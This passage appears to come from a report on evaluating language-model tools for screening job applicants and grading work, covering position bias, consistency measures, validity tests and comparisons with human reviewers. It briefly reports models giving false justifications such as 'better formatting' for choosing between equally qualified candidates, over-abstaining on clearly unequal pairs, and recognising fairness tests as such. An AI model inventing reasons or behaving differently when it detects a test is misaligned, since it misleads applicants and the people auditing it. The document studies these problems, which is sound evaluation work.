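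This may explain part of the disagreement, since Rozado's CVs were probably strong. But Roy and colleagues' baseline résumés met every requirement of the job, and the résumé placed later still had an advantage. The studies also used different models and prompts, and a prompt's wording affects at least the size of a position effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 with several versions of a prompt. The model favored early items under every version, but the strength of that preference varied about fivefold.

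An employer therefore cannot take a correction from published research, such as subtracting a fixed number of points from whoever is listed first. The employer has to measure the position effect with the model, prompt and number of applicants it will use, and do so separately for strong, middling and weak applicants. If being listed first helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones by the same amount, the average effect is zero, and a tester who looks only at the average will miss both effects.

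Labels can also affect a model's choice. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, distinguish a preference for a place in the list from a preference for a label such as "A" or "B". When Rozado replaced candidates' names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and showed each pair in both orders, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. This preference is much smaller than the effect of position, but a tester who always labels the first applicant "A" cannot separate the two. Showing each pair four times, once for each combination of order and labels, separates them.

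### Longer lists and different rivals

Testing a tool with two or four applicants gives little evidence of how it will rank 50 in one request. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models questions with one correct answer and between 5 and 160 options, including medical diagnoses. As the list grew, accuracy fell in every model family they tested, and the models more often chose options near the start. They also found the correct answer less often the later it appeared.

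The length of the text does not seem to be the main reason. When the researchers added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text instead of more options, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points on one set of general questions, although it fell by up to 8.5 points on diagnoses. The model still chose early options more often when the numbering was reversed, so the cause was their position rather than their low numbers. With 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 points when the researchers either split the list into small groups or combined the answers from several shuffled orders.

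The study did not involve job applicants, and most of the models were small, though a strong commercial model also got worse with more options. An application pool rarely has one correct answer, so the 20 points don't measure the gain an employer could expect. A tester should therefore use lists as long as the real ones and move the same applicant through early, middle and late positions.

To test whether the comparison group affects the result, the tester puts the same ten applicants in two lists with different rivals and counts how many of the 45 pairs among the ten change their relative order. Some of the new rivals should be plainly weak, because adding a weak option shifted models' preferences in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment.

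### Contradictions within a run

Comparing applicants two at a time avoids long lists, but the answers may not form a consistent ranking. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its answers form a circular triad, and no ranking of the three agrees with all of them. Who ranks first then depends on something other than the model's judgment, such as the method for combining the answers.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish contradictions within a run from disagreement between runs. A tool that put the applicants in a new random order for each run, and answered every comparison accordingly, would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. Another tool might give the same circular answers every time, so its runs would agree perfectly even though its answers conflict. An organization therefore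 has to measure both consistency within runs and agreement between them.

For consistency within a run, the researchers use a measure from 1940. If n applicants have all met each other once, without ties, and applicant i has won s(i) comparisons, the number of circular triads is

T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s(i),2),

where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of possible groups of three, and C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2. The largest possible number of circular triads is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

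ζ = 1 − T / T(max).

It is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose five applicants, A to E, have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form ten groups of three. The win counts give 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, so T = 10 − 7 = 3. The maximum T is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A single surprising answer can produce this result. If each applicant beats everyone later in the alphabet, except that E beats A, the three circular triads are A, B and E; A, C and E; and A, D and E. A and B tie for first place with three wins each. If E, the weakest applicant, had not applied, A would have won alone and had a clear claim to a single place.

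The coefficient depends on the size of the group. If a model answered by flipping a coin, a quarter of all triads would be circular. The average coefficient would be 0.5 for five applicants but only 0.09 for 30. A coefficient of 0.4 is therefore worse than average guessing in the first group and well above it in the second. The inconsistency rate, r = T / C(n,3), is easier to compare because it is simply the share of triads that are circular. (The paper's equation for r prints the number of pairs in the denominator, but its text and later formulas use the number of triples.)

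For agreement between runs, Pokharel and colleagues use Kendall's tau. A pair of applicants is concordant if both rankings put them in the same relative order, and discordant otherwise:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two runs rank five applicants the same way except that the top two are swapped, nine of the ten pairs of applicants are in the same order in both runs and one is reversed, so τ = 0.8. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, or 10% here.

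Tau can barely change even when the shortlist does. If 200 applicants compete for ten interviews and the tenth and eleventh swap places, a different person gets the last interview, but tau only falls from 1 to 0.9999. Also counting how many applicants appear on both shortlists would reveal the change.

### Results for housing and emergency care

Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on records of people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis and of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The models compared two cases at a time and picked the more vulnerable household or the patient staff should see first. Each run covered a random 40% of all pairs, with the two cases in random order, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking. They ran the process twice.

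| Records | Measure | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless families (698) | Consistency, ζ | 0.815 | 0.867 | 0.793 |
| | Agreement between runs, τ | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Homeless youth (561) | Consistency, ζ | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.839 |
| | Agreement between runs, τ | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients (500) | Consistency, ζ | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.819 |
| | Agreement between runs, τ | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

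Llama had the highest consistency on all three sets in the table and on a fourth set, of single homeless adults. Qwen had the highest agreement between runs on all four sets but the lowest consistency on the three in the table. Choosing a model by consistency alone would therefore have led to a different choice than using agreement alone.

Qwen's advantage is clear for families, where it reversed the order of 3.5% of pairs between its two runs, compared with 6% for Llama. For youth and emergency patients, its lead over the next model is about 0.001, which is too small to establish from two runs. The differences in consistency are more reliable because both runs gave nearly the same values. For emergency patients, about 2.5% of Llama's triads and 4.5% of Qwen's were circular.

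These are not hiring data, and an employer cannot use the figures to choose a model. The experiment also did not isolate the causes of disagreement, because the two runs differed in the pairs they covered, the order within those pairs, and the random draw.

The number of comparisons affects tau and the inconsistency rate differently. In a simulation with the coefficient of consistency held at 0.5, the tau between two runs was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100, because each item in the larger group took part in more comparisons. In the real records, the inconsistency rate stayed about the same as the group grew. An employer can therefore estimate that rate by comparing every pair among 30 applicants, which takes 435 judgments, but has to measure tau from two runs on the full group. More comparisons per applicant should help if consistency is high but tau is low. They won't remove the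 contradictions if consistency is low, although Qwen's results show that the final ranking can still be fairly stable.

Both measures work only if the order within each pair is random. Suppose a model always picks the first applicant, and the software always lists the earlier application first. The earliest applicant wins every comparison, the second earliest wins all but one, and so on. There are no circular triads and every run gives the same ranking, so both measures are a perfect 1, even though the model has ranked people by application date. With random order, the same model would in effect choose winners at random, and both measures would reveal the problem. Neither measure detects a bias unrelated to order.

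The prompts allowed the models to call a tie, but the formula for circular triads doesn't allow ties. Testers can count circular triads only in groups of three where every comparison has a clear winner, and report the share of ties separately. They also need to check the answers for contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues found that a model sometimes named one case in the decision line and argued for the other in its explanation, so they had another language model read the whole answer and extract the decision.

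### New wording and new models

Rewording the scoring instructions can change how strict a model is, and so who passes a fixed cutoff. Sunkavalli ranked the models by strictness under two wordings of the same standard. The two rankings agreed well for the Portuguese essays, with a tau of 0.89, but the tau was only 0.56 for a set of English essays. A model that was lenient with one wording could be among the stricter ones with the other.

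For a screening tool, the tester should compare both the average score and the list of people who pass. If a new wording lowers everyone's score by three points, tau stays at 1 and an employer who takes the top ten gets the same ten, but an employer with a cutoff of 70 rejects everyone who used to score from 70 to just under 73.

Replacing the model can have a much larger effect than repeating a request. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3, judged the same résumés and disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of them. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average scores. Sunkavalli found that the same essays scored an average of 133 points out of 1,000 lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

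To catch such shifts, Sunkavalli recommends keeping a fixed set of essays and scoring them again whenever the model changes. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Providers can also alter or withdraw a model on their own, and one of the 12 models became unavailable partway through the experiment. An organization should therefore also rerun its fixed set on a schedule, using the same order and wording each time, so that a difference beyond the usual run-to-run variation suggests that the model has changed.

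## Testing whether the better-qualified candidate is chosen

A tool that returns the same shortlist every time can still pick the wrong people. To check this, a tester has to know who should have been chosen. Hiring records don't show that, because employers only learn how well the people they hired do the job. Recruiters' past decisions are a poor substitute, because some were mistaken or prejudiced. Vendors publish little evidence of their own. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 companies that sell pre-employment assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies of its models.

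### Building pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues solved the problem by inventing pairs of applicants in which one has all the other's qualifications and more. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Take a job description and sort its qualifications into required and preferred.
2. Have a language model write a base résumé with every required qualification and no others.
3. Make weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones.
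4. For equal pairs, reword the base résumé without changing its qualifications, and give the two versions different names or affiliations.
5. Show each pair in random order, and have the tool give a brief reason and then answer "first", "second" or "abstain".

The researchers used 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, mostly in technology, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of résumés, because a model might favor its own writing. A tester can use new job descriptions to build pairs of résumés that are not in any model's training data, and an employer can build them from its own vacancies.

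### Two axioms and two measures

Let R(a) be the set of applicant a's qualifications that are relevant to the job. Castleman and colleagues state their two criteria for a valid tool as axioms:

- Strict preference: if R(a) ⊃ R(b), then a should win. Applicant a has all of b's relevant qualifications and at least one more.
- Indifference: if R(a) = R(b), then the tool should treat a and b as equal, whatever else differs between them.

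Each axiom has its own measure. Let S be the set of unequal pairs, E the set of equal pairs and P the tool's answer, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

criterion validity = (1/|S|) Σ 1[P = the stronger applicant]

discriminant validity = (1/|E|) Σ 1[P = abstain].

Criterion validity is the share of pairs with unequally qualified applicants in which the tool picks the stronger one. Discriminant validity is the share of pairs with equally qualified applicants in which it declines to choose.

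A tester needs both measures, because a tool that always abstains has perfect discriminant validity but never picks a candidate. Llama 3.3 70B tended to abstain. For software engineering jobs, it did so in 96% of equal pairs, but also 26% of unequal ones.

### How often models chose the stronger applicant

The table gives criterion validity by the number of qualifications that separated the two applicants. Where there are two figures, the lower is for the résumés Claude wrote and the higher is for those Gemini wrote. The last column gives the share of a model's errors in which it abstained instead of picking the weaker applicant.

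| Model | One | Two | Three | Errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% |
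| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 94% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were abstentions, so its criterion validity of 50% to 59% doesn't suggest guessing, although a tool that guessed and never abstained would be right half the time. If abstentions made up the same share of its errors at every level of difference, it picked the weaker applicant in only about 3% of the pairs that differed by one qualification. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher criterion validity on those pairs but picked the weaker applicant in about 22% of them.

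Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean toward abstaining when the stakes are high, because an applicant can lose the job if the model chooses wrongly, whereas abstaining only takes up some of a recruiter's time. This argument holds only if a person then reviews the two candidates.

Some of the counted errors are debatable. In one pair, the added qualification was a degree in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard, the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. An applicant with the right experience would meet that requirement without a degree, so abstaining may have been correct. In another pair, the stronger résumé had an extra sentence professing "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models abstained.

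The edits can also delete lines by accident. In one published example, the stronger résumé gains a line about AI translation tools but loses one about managing suppliers' budgets and service agreements. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. Experts disputed roughly a fifth of the similar edits by Roy and colleagues. An employer should therefore have recruiters read the pairs that a tool gets wrong before blaming the tool.

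Models overlooked a qualification more often when it appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé. Average criterion validity was 66% for these pairs, compared with 83% when the qualification appeared in the body. However, there were only 28 summary-only pairs, and nearly all involved soft skills.

### Real résumés and different wording

Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymized résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit. They added any required qualifications that were missing, then made weaker and stronger versions as before. Criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. It fell from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.94 to 0.87 for GPT-5, and from 0.72 to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models mostly abstained more often, perhaps because one extra skill stands out less in a longer, messier history. The test used only ten résumés for this job, so the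 size of the drop is uncertain, but figures from invented résumés are probably too favorable.

Rewording the prompt could move the two measures in opposite directions. When a person rephrased the instructions, Gemma 3 12B abstained more often. Its criterion validity, measured on unequal pairs, fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity, measured on equal pairs, rose from 0.37 to 0.89. An employer who tested only one kind of pair would see only one of these changes and misjudge the new prompt.

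### Equal candidates from different groups

For the equal pairs, the researchers signaled race and gender in two ways. Some résumés had names common among Black or White men or women. Others listed an award or a post in an organization, such as chair of a "Black Women in Computer Science Initiative". There were 2,224 pairs of each kind.

Most models abstained in less than 90% of these pairs. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in at least 95%, but Gemma 3 12B did so in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. A model choosing at random among the three possible answers would abstain in 33%.

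Models sometimes gave false reasons for picking one of two equal candidates. Some acknowledged that the qualifications were the same but then cited "better formatting", although the two résumés were formatted similarly. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for giving a definite answer. Claims about formatting are quick to check, so testers should read a sample of the reasons as well as count the choices.

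When a name signaled a candidate's group, models wrongly picked members of each group over equal rivals in 10% to 12% of pairs. When an award or organization did, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other three groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training meant to remove bias against minorities may have overcorrected. The signals themselves may also have contributed, because White men received honors from bodies such as a "European Men's Professional Association", which is much stranger on an American résumé than a Black professional association. The near-equal rates for names fit that explanation.

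When the models could not abstain, they again chose White men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, but Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model on unequal pairs, did show a difference.

Two of the paper's results by group are unreliable. The selection rates by race for software engineers are identical to those by gender for all nine models, which is probably a copying error. For unequal pairs, the paper reports that models overrated members of each group at rates of 39% to 46%, but its main results imply an average error rate of about 15%.

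### Newer runs

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and no published run of the full test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on equal candidates. The models declared a tie in every group of four otherwise identical applications, whether the names differed or only a detail such as a hobby did.

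This is better than any model did in the older experiment, but the task was easier because the applications were identical except for one detail. Castleman and colleagues had reworded theirs, so a model had to recognize that two different texts described the same qualifications. Also, when asked in an open question what the request was for, the newer models called it a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time. Their ties don't show how they would choose between two equally good applicants who write differently.

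*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* adapts the test to tools that score applicants one at a time. The stronger applicant has to get the higher score, so ties count as errors. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of six small open models, at 78.1%, but 29.6% of the comparisons based on its scores came out differently when only the presentation of the résumés changed. The study dates from September 2026, but the models are older, and its figures are weak evidence about current commercial models.

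### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a tool makes no errors in a test. Its true error rate could still be above zero, and the number of pairs limits how far above. If the true rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If there are no errors, the bound is 1% with 300 pairs, 3% with 100, and nearly 10% with 30. With 300 pairs, one error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

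The tester has to decide beforehand whether an abstention counts as an error. When applicants differed in one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4's error rate was about 10% if abstentions counted as errors and probably under 1% if they didn't. The 300 pairs also have to be similar to the applicants the model will compare in practice. A model that makes no errors on applicants who differ in three qualifications may still make frequent errors on those who differ in one, and finalists are more likely to be closely matched.

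Pairs made from the same base résumé are not independent, since a model that misreads one version will probably misread others. If each base résumé supplies m pairs and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then n pairs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 pairs, six to a résumé and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 150, and the bound after a perfect result doubles to 2%. Running the same pair ten times adds no new pairs at all. The safest design uses a new base résumé for every pair.

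When a test groups its pairs, the tester can resample whole groups instead of single pairs. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* does this with its 17 occupations. It draws 17 occupations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results give the margin of error. For one keyword-matching program with a criterion validity of 49%, the range was 37% to 60%.

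### When each candidate leads on something

Neither axiom applies when one applicant has a master's degree and the other has more experience, because neither set of qualifications contains the other.

Most real pairs are probably like this. Suppose a job lists ten qualifications and each applicant has each one with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. The chance that one applicant's set contains the other's, or equals it, is

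2 × (3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

The axioms would therefore not determine which candidate is better qualified in 89% of pairs, or in 66% with six qualifications. These percentages are too high because real qualifications tend to be correlated, but close competitors for the same job will often have different strengths.

Even a perfect result also gives almost no information about trade-off rates. A tool that awards ten points for a minor certificate and one for each year of experience would always prefer an applicant who has everything a rival has plus something more, so it would satisfy the first axiom. But it would also rank a newcomer with the certificate above someone with nine years' experience but no certificate. The test shows that each qualification counts in the right direction, but measuring how much it counts requires a factorial design.

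### Whether good choices between pairs make a good ranking

Castleman and colleagues claim that a tool that is valid on pairs of applicants can also rank a whole pool, because its preferences contain no cycles and software can therefore always sort the applicants into a coherent order. This is true if each applicant has all the qualifications of the next one down, but it fails when applicants have different strengths, as a rule from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) shows.

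Tversky's employer cares most about a test of intelligence but knows that the test is imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the higher scorer. Otherwise, the more experienced applicant wins. Take three applicants:

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 6 |
| B | 75 | 4 |
| C | 78 | 2 |

A and B are only three points apart in score, so A beats B on experience, and B beats C for the same reason. But C scores six points higher than A, so C beats A, and the three form a circular triad.

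The rule still passes both of Castleman and colleagues' tests, provided it picks the higher scorer when experience is equal. It then always picks an applicant who is at least as good on both score and experience and better on one, and it rates identical applicants as equal. Its criterion validity and discriminant validity would both be 100%, even though it gives no coherent ranking of A, B and C.

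Sorting software can hide inconsistent choices and let the order of comparisons decide who gets the job. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. To save time, the software may compare only A with B and B with C, infer that A beats C, and rank A first. If it instead compares B with C and then C with A, it ranks B first.

Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He showed 36 undergraduates pairs of invented college applicants with ratings for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and selected the 15 whose choices seemed to follow such a rule. He then gave them new profiles designed to produce cycles. In 30.7% of the groups of three profiles, the students' majority choices formed a cycle, compared with 19.9% expected from consistent preferences plus random error. None of the students had noticed their inconsistency. *Transitivity of preferences*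 (2011) reexamines these data and more than 20 other studies and argues that clear evidence of such inconsistency is still lacking. The dispute is about how people behave, so it doesn't affect the logic of the counterexample.

Language models do produce cycles, at least outside hiring. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model used a single ranking with random noise, and A beat B in 60% of runs and B beat C in 70%, then A should beat C in at least 70%. The models violated this condition more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. They suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent, much as a committee of consistent voters can produce a circular result. Buchanan and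 Foster, by contrast, found almost no cycles when models chose between investment portfolios, so the problem depends on the task.

Cycles can also affect many cases even when their average rate is low. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the model, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries were circular, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular group. In hiring, a vacancy corresponds to a document and its applicants to the summaries, and a single cycle among the top applicants can make the winner arbitrary.

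An employer who wants a ranking from paired choices should include applicants with different strengths in the test, compare every pair and count the circular triads, in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, as Pokharel and colleagues did. Scoring each applicant separately avoids such cycles within a run, because scores can always be put in order, but that order may still reflect the wrong trade-offs. To test the trade-offs, recruiters can write pairs in which each applicant is stronger in some respect, and agree on the right answer before they see the tool's.

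## Comparing the model with human reviewers and later performance

Pairs of invented applicants have a known right answer because the tester built it in. For real applicants, an organization can compare the model's choices with the judgments of experienced reviewers and with how well the people selected later do at work or in their studies. Both standards are flawed. Reviewers disagree, so no model can match them all. Later results exist only for applicants who were selected, and they depend on much besides ability.

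### How closely reviewers agree with each other

In some fields, two human reviewers' scores correlate at barely more than 0.2, so a model whose scores correlate with a reviewer's at 0.2 does almost as well as a second reviewer. A fair test therefore needs at least two people to score the same applications independently, so that the model's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), for example, compared the gap between human and model scores for freelancers' proposals with the gap between two human readers' scores.

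In grant review, the benchmark for a model can be low. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Reviewers scored every application, and members of a funding panel then scored the shortlisted ones. Six open models scored the same applications. Gemma 3 27B's scores, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, came closest to the reviewers' scores. The table gives average correlations.

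| | One reviewer | One panel member | Average of the reviewers | Average of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The model agreed with a reviewer slightly less than another reviewer did, but its agreement was far lower than the panel members'. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their 0.38 does not measure agreement between independent judgments. The model also received only two sections of each application, and it is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

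A vendor could point out that 0.26 is higher than 0.24 and claim that the model beats human reviewers. But the 0.26 is a correlation with the average of several reviewers, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, so almost any sensible score correlates better with it. If two reviewers correlate at r, one reviewer's correlation with the average of k others is about

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.24 and three other reviewers, this comes to 0.34, which is the right figure to compare with the model's 0.26.

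Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, cite correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between grant reviewers and argue that this disagreement limits how well any other method can agree with them. But that limit is higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other. By the square-root rule from test theory, if two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, a perfect judge of quality could correlate with either one at up to √0.24 ≈ 0.49. A model that agrees with reviewers as well as they agree with each other can therefore still improve.

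A model that agrees with human reviewers can also reproduce their prejudices. Sandström and Thelwall tested models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. A well-known 1997 study of the same applications had shown that women needed to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that reproduced those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias against women.

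An organization can run the comparison on its own applications, but a small sample gives only a rough answer. With 100 applications, a correlation near 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the test could not distinguish the model's 0.19 from the reviewers' 0.24. The sample should include applications that the model scored low, and the reviewers should not see the model's scores beforehand.

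### Agreement in one place does not carry over to another

Human reviewers agree more closely when marking university work than when reviewing grants. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies in which two markers' scores for British psychology assignments correlated at 0.47 to 0.93, and two examiners' blind marks for exam answers correlated at 0.47 to 0.72. A correlation of 0.4 between a model's scores and a human's would therefore be impressive for grants but below the usual range for student essays.

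Their own results show how much a model's agreement with people varies between universities. The table gives each model's rank correlation with the official marks.

| Model | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

GPT-5.4 agreed more closely with the markers at Cambridge than with those at the other two universities. Judged by the older studies, its marks at Cambridge were about as close to the official ones as a second marker's might be, but its agreement elsewhere was always below the human range. Differences in the mix of good and bad work accounted for only 12% of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest came from larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan on work of similar quality, which could be due to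 the assignments, the students' writing or the markers.

The prompt also affected the size of the errors, more for some models than others. Across 27 versions of the prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, and GPT-5.4's only from 8.8 to 9.5. Gemini did best overall without a rubric, but at Cambridge its best prompt included the full rubric. Some of these differences between universities may be chance, since the Cambridge comparison of prompts used only 27 assignments. Still, a university can't assume that a model and prompt that worked elsewhere will match its own staff's marks.

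Agreement between several models cannot replace a human benchmark, because the models may share the same errors. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, when they would have expected 19% if the errors were independent. Manchester Metropolitan had the highest agreement among the models and the lowest agreement between the models and people.

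### Purdue's 1,200 statements of purpose

Aggarwal and colleagues at Purdue University describe how the university used a model to score applications to its 2026 summer research program for undergraduates. About 3,000 people applied, and staff used fixed requirements, such as a minimum grade average, to reduce the pool to about 1,200.

The program's coordinator scored sample statements, about three each at the high, medium and low levels. The team gave these to the model as examples and adjusted the prompt until its scores matched the coordinator's. They also rewrote the rubric, replacing phrases the model handled badly, such as "contagious enthusiasm", with things a reader could look for, such as whether the applicant had applied for competitive opportunities. For each score, the model had to quote the statement and give both good and bad points.

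This tuning probably helped, but the team changed the prompt until the scores on the sample statements agreed, so their agreement is not evidence of how well the model scores the rest. Corsi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their prompts on a fifth of the assignments and reporting results on the others.

The team tried three OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 followed the rubric most closely, GPT-4o was more lenient or inconsistent with weak statements, and GPT-5-mini's analysis was too shallow. Total scores could range from 0 to 18. When GPT-5.2 gave an applicant at least 13 points, the highest and lowest of the three models' scores differed by about 2 points or less on average. When it gave fewer than 10, the average gap was 4 or more. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that weak statements leave more room for interpretation, but GPT-4o's leniency toward them would produce the same pattern.

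GPT-5.2 scored all the statements overnight for $25. The coordinator went through the applicants in order of total score, checked the quotations and flagged promising candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the model did not shortlist anyone. But the coordinator's review took about four hours, an average of 12 seconds per applicant, so the order probably had a strong influence on who got a careful reading. The coordinator was unlikely to notice a good statement that the model had wrongly scored low.

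In earlier years, a team of human graders took several weeks to score the statements. Purdue did not formally compare the model's scores with human ones, so the deployment shows that the method is fast and cheap, but not how well it agrees with the graders it replaced. Two former graders could have scored a random sample of 100 statements to provide a first estimate of that agreement.

### A tool that rarely says no

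In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) had nine models play a recruiter at a large Chinese technology company. Each model read nine candidates' completed personality questionnaires for a software job and rated each candidate "strongly recommend", "recommend with reservations" or "not recommended". None of the 81 ratings was "not recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended all nine candidates.

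Language models, not real applicants, filled in eight of the nine questionnaires. They were told to answer strategically and win a strong recommendation. The ninth questionnaire contained the researchers' reference answers. High ratings may therefore have been reasonable for some of the candidates. When two human volunteers filled in the questionnaire, GPT-5-chat recommended both only with reservations, so it was able to give the middle verdict.

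Even so, a tool that behaves this way can't choose who gets a limited number of places. Suppose 200 people apply for ten interviews and 60 would do the job well. If the tool approves 190 and all ten rejections are correct, the share of suitable people among those approved rises only from 30% to 32%, and the employer still has to eliminate 180 people another way. If the tool instead approves 20 people and 15 of them are suitable, the share rises to 75%.

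A simple agreement rate can hide this problem if recruiters also approve most applicants. An employer should instead use balanced accuracy and report how many applicants the tool rejects.

Asking a model for a score instead of a verdict helps only if the model spreads its scores across the scale. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), nine recent models rated answers to interview questions from 1 to 5, but their ratings had only as much variety as ratings split evenly between two grades.

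### Results for rejected applicants are missing

Later performance seems a better standard than reviewers' opinions, since the purpose of selection is to find people who will do well. But without results for the rejected applicants, a good tool can look useless, as an invented example with eight applicants shows:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
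| Tool's score | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Job performance (1 to 8) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Across all eight candidates, score and performance correlate at 0.76. The employer hires the four highest scorers, E to H, who are also the four best workers. But among those four, the correlation is zero, so an employer who sees only their results would conclude that the scores are unrelated to performance.

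The correlation falls because selection narrows the range of scores. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by that among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is

r(hired) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in the whole pool, scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top tenth. Then u is about 0.41, and the correlation among those hired is 0.23.

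The employer has everyone's scores, so it can calculate u and reverse the formula:

r = r(hired) / √(r(hired)² + u²(1 − r(hired)²)).

This correction assumes that score and performance have a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout, and that the employer selected on the score alone. Recruiters usually consider other things too. Someone hired despite a low score probably impressed them in another way and may do better than most low scorers would have. This weakens the correlation further, and the correction doesn't account for it. The correction also magnifies chance errors, so it can't make a result from four people reliable.

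Employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed, which can also make a bad tool look good. If all ten new hires do well, the employer may credit the tool, though the ten applicants who just missed the cutoff might have done equally well. The employer can test this by hiring a few people by lottery from applicants who scored near the cutoff and seeing how the lower scorers perform. According to Thelwall and colleagues, some research funders already use lotteries among applications that pass a first review, for reasons of cost and fairness.

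The outcome can be a poor measure of merit. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a sound vaccine idea that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. In hiring, a supervisor's rating is another human judgment, and whether someone stays in a job depends partly on the pay.

### Studies that followed real applicants

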